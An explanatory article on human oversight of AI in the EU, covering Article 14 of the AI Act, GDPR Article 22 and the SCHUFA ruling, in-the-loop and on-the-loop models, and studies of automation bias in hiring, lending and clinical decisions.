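# Human oversight requirements for AI and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

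## What human oversight means: a person in the loop, on the loop or in command

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system in use by people who can understand, correct, override or stop it. Many laws and guidelines require it where AI helps make serious decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. The best-known European texts are the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote in 2019, and Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Article 14 will apply to "high-risk" systems from December 2027. The term "human oversight" covers different arrangements, in which an organisation may have an employee approve every decision, have someone watch a system that decides by itself, or leave the system's daily operation alone and decide only whether to use it.

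Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post and uses software to rank them. The software compares each CV with the job description and with data on past hires, scores every applicant and shows a recruiter a "top 5". The recruiter can still look further down the list or ignore it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes a tool of this kind in its guidance on the AI Act and warns that the ranking could push down or exclude applicants of a certain gender or with disabilities.

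The recruiter is there to catch such errors. If the software marked down a two-year gap that was parental leave, or failed to recognise a foreign diploma, she can see this by reading the file and move the applicant up. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible good result, such as a fairer outcome. By that standard, the recruiter contributes something only if at least some applicants get a better decision than the software alone would have given them, which signing the list does not achieve by itself.

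Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the company that develops the ranking software and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it under its own authority is the deployer. The recruiter, whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system, is the overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that the Act requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to pick people with the skill to do so.

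These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum or recruitment. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

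In *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines on classification to mean that human involvement alone does not change whether a system is high-risk. Under this reading, human involvement counts only as evidence that the software does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. The ranking tool does more than that because its scores are a primary input to the choice of whom to interview, so the employer cannot avoid the high-risk label by pointing to the recruiter's involvement.

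### The three modes in the 2019 Ethics Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up, wrote the Guidelines. Its 52 members came from academia, business and civil society, according to Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI*. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official summary, lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first is "human agency and oversight", and the others include technical robustness, privacy and accountability. In July 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

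In a policy paper published the same day, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission supported the seven requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. It noted, however, that the Guidelines are non-binding and create no new legal obligations. The paper also repeated the group's definitions of three ways to achieve oversight.

*Human-in-the-loop* means human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system", though the definition includes the caveat that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". For the employer with 400 applications, it means no one receives an invitation or a rejection until the recruiter has dealt with that person's file. At three minutes a file, that takes 20 hours for one vacancy, and an employer who bought the software to save those hours will be tempted to have the recruiter spend less time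 on each file.

*Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitor its operation. Here the software could send out invitations and rejections by itself. The recruiter would help choose the criteria beforehand and then monitor the results, such as the share of women among the applicants the software invites.

*Human-in-command*, the broadest of the three, is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. The person in command is more likely to be the head of personnel than the recruiter. She might allow the software for warehouse jobs but not for senior posts, set how far recruiters may depart from the ranking, or stop using the software. An employer can combine this mode with either of the others.

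The Commission added that, all else being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. An employer who lets the software reject people unaided therefore needs better evidence in advance that the ranking is accurate and fair than an employer whose recruiter reads every file. The Commission also accepts lighter supervision when the stakes are lower, as with an application that suggests an unsuitable book compared with one that misdiagnoses a cancer. The rule is sensible within limits, but by treating human checking as a partial substitute for testing, the Commission assumes that the person who reads every file catches the errors.

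### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

EU law had a rule about human involvement before the Guidelines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply, for example, where national law authorises such decisions and protects the people concerned. People who face these decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and they can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

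Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human participation takes a decision outside the article, an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter click on each rejection, and critics have long complained that the article invites this sort of rubber-stamping. A harder problem arises when a person in a separate organisation formally makes the decision but relies heavily on a computer-generated number.

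That was the situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will meet their payment commitments. It sells these scores to banks and other clients. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a lender rejected a consumer's credit application because of a SCHUFA score, and that the consumer asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. The dispute reached the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, even though the lender, rather than SCHUFA, had refused the credit.

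The Court answered that the score can itself be the decision. This was its first interpretation of Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Under the order, which the law firm Michalsons reproduces, a credit agency that calculates such a score automatically engages in automated individual decision-making where a third party "draws strongly on that probability value" to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The case then returned to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption permits the scoring anyway.

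The order sets no threshold for "strongly" and covers only credit agencies, but its reasoning seems to apply more widely. If an outside firm scores the 400 applicants and the employer interviews whoever scores highest, the score may fall under Article 22 even though the recruiter formally makes the decision. The EDPS, which expressly offers no legal interpretation, similarly advises deployers to presume that the system is deciding when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly.

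### Gates and switches

Article 22 and the Guidelines do not fully specify how a person must be involved in a decision to count as part of it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to settle this by looking at how people causally affect outcomes. They object that writers now use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator who labels examples while a system is learning and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, although the two affect outcomes in entirely different ways.

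Baum and Laux's test starts by removing the person's contribution. If the process can then produce no decision, the person is in the loop, and Baum and Laux call them a gate. If the process still produces a decision, but the person could have stepped in to prevent, change or override it, or to alter the process itself, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) records a common usage close to this, in which people on the loop are supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and people are out of the loop when a system runs without human input or intervention.

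A mandatory sign-off and a veto window differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under a mandatory sign-off, the rejection letter stays in the system until the recruiter approves it, however routine her approval has become. Under a veto window, the letter goes out after, say, 48 hours unless she stops it. An older and influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if the machine had only slightly more authority in the second. Baum and Laux think the scale misses a difference in kind, and the example supports them, because an overworked recruiter would create a backlog under the sign-off, while under the veto rejections would go out without her reading them.

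A switch need not be a person at a screen. Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by when the person can act:

- *Synchronous*: the person can intervene before the particular decision takes effect. The veto window belongs here. So does a recruiter who looks each evening through the letters due to go out at midnight, since what counts is whether she can still stop a letter and not how many hours have passed.
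- *Asynchronous*: the person reviews past decisions, for instance in a weekly audit, and corrects how the system will behave in future. The applicants it has already rejected stay rejected, unless someone reopens their cases.
- *Anticipatory*: the person sets limits before the system runs, observes how it behaves and revises them. An employer might bar the software from rejecting anyone who holds the required licence, and change that rule after seeing a month of results.

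Automatic emergency braking shows why Baum and Laux want an anticipatory form of being on the loop. The car brakes too fast for the driver to veto it, so nobody is on the loop synchronously. But someone who can adjust the sensitivity or the distance at which the brakes engage shapes what the car may do, and is therefore on the loop in the anticipatory sense. If no one can revise the setting during the system's life, Baum and Laux treat it as ordinary design rather than human involvement in the system's operation. It is debatable whether adjusting a threshold should count as being on the loop, since the person who does it may never see a single decision.

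The answers also depend on which process one considers. In the same car, the driver may be a gate for lane changes, if the car asks for confirmation, and a switch for the choice of route. The ranking software also divides the roles this way, with less comfortable results. The recruiter is a gate for hiring, because nobody gets the job without her approval. But she is at most a switch for the applicant in 212th place, who is rejected by default and whose file she never opens. SCHUFA can be described in the same way. A loan officer who must approve each loan is a gate in the lending process, but no one need be a gate in the scoring process, and the Court was willing to treat the scoring itself as the decision. Baum and Laux say their analysis helps to frame that legal question but does not settle it.

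Baum and Laux differ most sharply from the Guidelines on what counts as oversight. The expert group offered all three of its modes as ways to achieve it. For Baum and Laux, oversight is always a form of being on the loop, because an overseer stands outside a process and has the power to correct it. The overseer must also be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. On this view, a recruiter who must click "approve" 400 times is part of the process and does not oversee it. Baum and Laux suggest that a well-prepared person who can intervene, as Article 14 requires, may protect people better than one who must approve each decision, as the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

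They accept that one person can hold both roles, and that a small firm may have nobody else. But they warn that someone who runs a process all day may lose the distance needed to criticise it. To counter this, they propose having an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the software to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

The definitions also differ in smaller ways. The expert group defines human-on-the-loop as intervention during design and monitoring in use. It does not mention the power to change a live decision, which Baum and Laux treat as the central case. Monitoring without any power to correct would not qualify under Baum and Laux's test. On a generous reading of the Guidelines, a recruiter who can veto every letter could count as "in the loop" because she can intervene in every decision cycle, whereas Baum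 and Laux place her firmly on the loop.

Human-in-command has no equivalent in their scheme. Some of it, such as setting the limits of recruiters' discretion, could fall under the anticipatory form. But their scheme covers only involvement while a system is running, so the Guidelines' term is still useful for the decision not to buy the software.

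## What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what people must be able to do with a high-risk system, and the provider and deployer choose an arrangement that makes this possible. It does not use the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the article; the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes in its five paragraphs.

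### Design, aim and proportion

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The duty therefore starts before any employer buys the software. If a tool ranks job applicants and nobody can find out why one of them is in 212th place, the provider probably cannot fix the defect by writing in the manual that a person must check the results.

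Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An example of such misuse is a recruiter treating the ranking tool's "top 5" as the only candidates. Oversight matters "in particular" where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The tool's provider should first look for and correct bias against women, and the recruiter deals with the errors that remain. This is stricter than the Commission's 2019 position, which treated human checking and testing as partial substitutes.

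Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that hides the score until the recruiter has noted her own opinion, or specify that the employer must have a colleague reread 20 rejected files each week. In either case the provider, not the deployer, has to identify the measure before the tool goes on the market.

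Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only provision in Article 14 that requires human confirmation before every action. Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption is significant because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these authorities.

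### The job-applicant tool under paragraph 4

Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below all use the employer with 400 applications and a ranking tool. The Act does not prescribe the features they describe, which are only one way to comply.

**(a) Understand and monitor the system.** The recruiter must understand what the tool can and cannot do, and be able to notice odd behavior. The provider documents the tool's training data and which CVs it handles badly, such as those with foreign diplomas. It also builds a display that compares, for example, the share of women among all applicants with their share of the top 50. The employer trains the recruiter on these weaknesses before she starts and tells her whom to contact if applicants with foreign diplomas start ranking lower.

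**(b)** The recruiter must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider might put a reminder next to the ranking, or ask the recruiter for her own assessment first. The employer covers the problem in training, and should avoid praising recruiters for clearing the list quickly.

**(c) Interpret the output correctly.** If an applicant scores 62, the provider has to explain whether that is a probability or a point on an arbitrary scale, whether the gap between 62 and 64 means anything, and which parts of the CV lowered the score. The employer needs a recruiter who knows the job well enough to judge whether those parts are good reasons for a lower score, and should not set a cut-off at 63 if the tool is not that precise.

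**(d) Decide not to use the system, or override it.** The provider lets the recruiter open any of the 400 files, move an applicant up and reopen a rejection. The employer gives her permission to do this without asking a manager each time. She should also be able to choose not to use the tool for a whole vacancy, for example when the job is too new for data on past hires to be useful.

**(e) Intervene or stop the system safely.** If a tool that sorts CVs also sends the rejection letters, the provider has to make sure that its "stop" button holds back the unsent letters and keeps every application intact. The employer decides who may stop the tool and plans how to carry on without it, because a recruiter will hesitate to press the button if nobody has time to read 400 files by hand.

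### The employer's duties and the fines

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, but Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). These are separate conditions. A recruiter using a tool that ranks applicants may have completed the vendor's course and still not recognise a good welder's CV. Another may spot the tool's mistakes but lack the authority to depart from its ranking. The Act does not define "support", but it must include time, and the EDPS's TechDispatch on human oversight (2025) advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review".

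The employer may decide how to use its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures, but it must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the tool operates. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform both the provider (or distributor) and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, though they may not learn how carefully anyone checked the tool's ranking.

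Neither the provider nor the employer can make up for the other's failure. Training does not help a recruiter interpret a score that the provider has not explained, and even a clear display is of little use if the employer allows the recruiter only ten seconds per file.

Breaches of these duties can lead to fines under Article 99 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The breaches listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* include those of Article 26, which covers deployers, and Article 16, which obliges providers to make their systems comply with requirements such as Article 14. For an employer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, limits fines to the lower of the two amounts for "small mid-caps", firms that have just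 outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A software firm in that class with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

### What "effectively" means

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it does not define the word. It could mean that the overseer must have a real ability to intervene, or that the provider or deployer must prove that interventions work, for instance that recruiters do find and correct a hiring tool's mistakes. An employer whose recruiter can override the tool but has not changed a ranking in two years might comply under the first reading but not the second.

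Much of the wording supports the capacity reading. Paragraph 1 concerns systems that people "can" oversee, and paragraph 4 concerns what the provider enables them to do. Oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risks, which is a weaker requirement than actually doing so. The overseer must remain aware of automation bias but need not be free of it. The article contains no error rate, no minimum number of overrides and no duty to measure whether decisions improve. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" also fits a flexible duty better than a fixed standard of proof.

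Yet the word "effectively" would add little if a working stop button were enough. Under paragraph 2, oversight exists to reduce the risks that remain after other safeguards, which it cannot do if it catches nothing. Paragraph 3 also suggests that oversight has to work, because nobody can tell whether a measure is commensurate with a risk without some idea of how far it lowers that risk. Several of the abilities in paragraph 4 also imply success, such as understanding the system "properly" and interpreting its output "correctly".

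Article 14 best supports an intermediate reading, in which a provider should have evidence that a competent person, working under realistic conditions, can notice the important errors and correct them in time. It gives less support for a duty on every employer to prove that its recruiters' interventions have improved its hiring. The European standards bodies seem to be moving towards some testing. They are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The table of contents in the German standards institute's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and limits to residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures.

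Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. It sets that requirement only for biometric matches. An employer may still need to involve a person in each decision for other reasons, particularly Article 22 of the GDPR.

Human approval is not always enough. A recruiter who approves all 400 results without understanding the scores lacks the abilities in points (a) and (c). If her manager reverses every change she makes, she lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. If she approves only the five names at the top, her approval does not help a qualified applicant ranked 212th.

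### AI agents that act too fast to check

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, such as searching databases, writing messages and changing records. Suppose the employer replaces its ranking tool with an agent that screens applicants in a written chat, books interviews and sends rejections. If the agent takes ten actions for each of 400 applicants, it takes 4,000 actions in total, perhaps in one night. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need more than 33 hours.

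As with the ranking tool, putting a person in charge of the agent does not take it out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases the classification on whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. In one of the Commission's examples, software runs background checks on applicants and flags some as "high risk". A person formally reviews the results, but the system is still high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances.

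The provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the agent into parts. A module that only converts CVs into another file format might be exempt on its own. But when an agent's linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission treats them as one system, and it says it does this to stop providers from using system design to avoid the rules.

Article 14 would apply to the hiring agent, but complying would be difficult. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the level of autonomy, so an agent needs more oversight than a ranking tool, even though a person can follow less of what it does. One option is to let the agent search and schedule freely but hold rejections until the recruiter has looked at them in the morning. The provider could also limit how many messages the agent sends per hour and have it alert someone if the pattern of rejections changes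 suddenly.

Points (d) and (e) are still hard to apply. The recruiter cannot override an action she does not know about, and she cannot unsend a letter, although she can reopen the application. Stopping the agent halfway might leave 200 people assessed under a faulty rule and 200 not assessed at all. To count as a "safe state", the halt would presumably have to leave a clear record of what the agent did, so that she could treat both groups alike.

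For agents, the two readings of "effectively" lead to quite different products. A log and a stop button might satisfy the capacity reading, even if the recruiter usually discovers a mistake after the letters have gone. On the results reading, the provider would have to show that a warning reaches someone in time to prevent the harm. The results reading fits the article better for actions that are hard to undo, since oversight that always comes too late does not minimise the risk to the people already affected. If the provider cannot show that someone could intervene in time, it should make the agent wait for approval before such actions, or block them.

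The draft standard prEN 18229-3 evidently covers this problem. The contents list in the DIN edition includes clauses on the time available to react and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review resembles Baum and Laux's asynchronous oversight, and both come too late for the applicants already rejected.

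Official advice on AI agents is only beginning. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, met on 16 November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's members discussed agents as one possible subject for their future work.

### Dates, guidelines and the missing standard

No provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council signed a regulation amending the Act on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to the slow establishment of national authorities.

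The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using a ranking tool from 2026 for years without any duty under Article 14 or 26, as long as the provider does not substantially redesign it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

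The guidelines on classification are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It will also cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, which would be the natural place to explain "effectively".

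Providers are also waiting for the standard. If the EU cites prEN 18229-3 in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the standard is intended primarily for those who put AI systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to give an employer a figure for how many files a recruiter can properly read in an hour. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. Later that month, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, listed one finished harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest as under development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

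To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, announced that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive public enquiry. Any comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If the bodies use this shortcut for prEN 18229-3, an objection raised in October 2026 may not affect the first edition. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed.

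AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has issued practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the European standards are ready. It intends to update the recommendations as the standards develop.

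## Automation bias and the limits of human checking

Article 14 relies on overseers to notice when a high-risk system is wrong. The only psychological obstacle it names is automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

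In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person adopts wrong output without examining it critically. A recruiter makes an omission error if she never opens the file of a good welder ranked 212th because nothing on the screen drew her attention to it. She makes a commission error if she invites an unqualified applicant because the software gave him a high score.

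People can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Deliberate rubber-stamping is a different problem. A recruiter who approves a list unread to meet a deadline may have no opinion about the software, so a warning about automation bias will not help her, though more time might.

### When an overseer reduces errors

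Some simple arithmetic shows when an overseer improves outcomes, which is the EDPS's test of effective oversight. Suppose the system is wrong at rate *e*. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. The total error rate is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. The error rate without her is *e*, so she reduces errors only if *f* < *ec*/(1 − *e*).

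The more accurate the software is, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make before her checking adds more errors than it removes. Suppose a recruiter checks the software's results for the same 400 job applicants and corrects half of its errors. If the software is wrong about 10% of applicants, it makes 40 mistakes and she corrects 20. To reduce the total number of errors, she must wrongly change fewer than 20 of the 360 correct results, or about 5.6%. If the software is wrong about only 1%, it makes four mistakes and she corrects two, so she must wrongly change fewer than two of the 396 correct results, or about 0.5%.

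The formula assumes that each case has a known correct answer, that there are only two options, so reversing a wrong output corrects it, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit on *f* is ten times higher. The examples also keep *c* at 50% for both error rates, which is probably too high for the overseer of the better system, since people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

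In a medical trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings done with AI (2.3%), and the pathologists still reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 (21.7%). But they gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 of the 5,144 readings where the AI was right, so *f* was about 6.7%, above the limit of 0.5%.

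The AI alone was right 97.7% of the time, while the pathologists were right 91.7% of the time with it and 83.2% without it. The AI made the pathologists more accurate, but their review made the final diagnoses less accurate than the AI's own. Automation bias explains little of that loss. The pathologists adopted a wrong AI diagnosis in 93 readings, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without the AI. Ignoring correct AI diagnoses led to far more errors. In 324 readings, the pathologists were wrong without the AI and stayed wrong when it showed them the correct answer. The trial is a limited test of oversight because the pathologists were asked to diagnose the cases, not to look for the AI's errors.

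### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. As a stand-in for work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan and decided how much to pay back.

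The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" AI ignored both. The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which AI they had, warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

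Participants followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues add that participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite having been told which one they had. The report also compares participants' results with what they would have achieved by always following the AI:

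| Average result of the chosen applicants | No AI | With generic AI | With fair AI | Always following generic AI | Always following fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Although participants followed the AI loosely, it still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against Italians. According to the conference paper, they also discriminated against women, but in the full report's detailed results, the preference for women weakened overall and reversed only among male participants.

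Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants lost money by ignoring the advice, which fits that conclusion, but their failure to treat discriminatory advice differently from fair advice is a more serious problem for oversight. An overseer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has *c* = *f* in the formula, and reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

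Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and the payment scheme rewarded most participants for following even the discriminatory AI, but real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, continuously monitoring outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

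### Clinicians and wrong advice

Studies of clinicians give clearer evidence of over-reliance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in short case reports. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. An AI estimated how likely each cause was.

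The researchers analysed a set of predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. For these conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. In the formula, the advice lowered *c* from roughly 62% to 50%. Human review still helped a great deal on these decisions, because the AI alone would have been right on only about 11% of them. The figures do not measure how often the clinicians would have overridden correct predictions.

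Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The AI improved their estimates overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

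*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which produced the most dramatic figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated. The first ten were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate, so the size of the drop may not carry over to practice.

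People may also defer to advice in general, whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Over-reliance does not appear everywhere, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not prove that the physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

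The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports its finding that people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also did worse where the AI outperformed people than where it did not.

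The error arithmetic suggests that this pattern arises partly because an accurate system leaves an overseer few errors to correct and many correct outputs to change wrongly. It also suggests that a recruiter is most useful when she has information the software lacks, such as the reason for a gap in a CV.

### Tests of remedies

One proposed remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 134 of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful predictions. Accuracy on these decisions was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the predictions and 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians failed to give needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI.

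Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Hiding wrong advice prevented some commission errors, but it seems to have caused something close to omission errors. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a real system would have to decide without them. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before showed little of this problem, but the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

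Another remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. An employer who asks the recruiter to note her own opinion first can expect to keep some of the benefit of the software. It is less clear whether this also protects her against wrong scores. The experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues had judged each image alone two weeks before they saw the AI's estimate, and they still gave that estimate almost as much weight as their own. However, a judgement made two weeks earlier is a weaker safeguard than an opinion written down moments before the score appears.

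Asking people to check everything is not a promising remedy. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The study was not designed to measure which approach catches more errors, so it is better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

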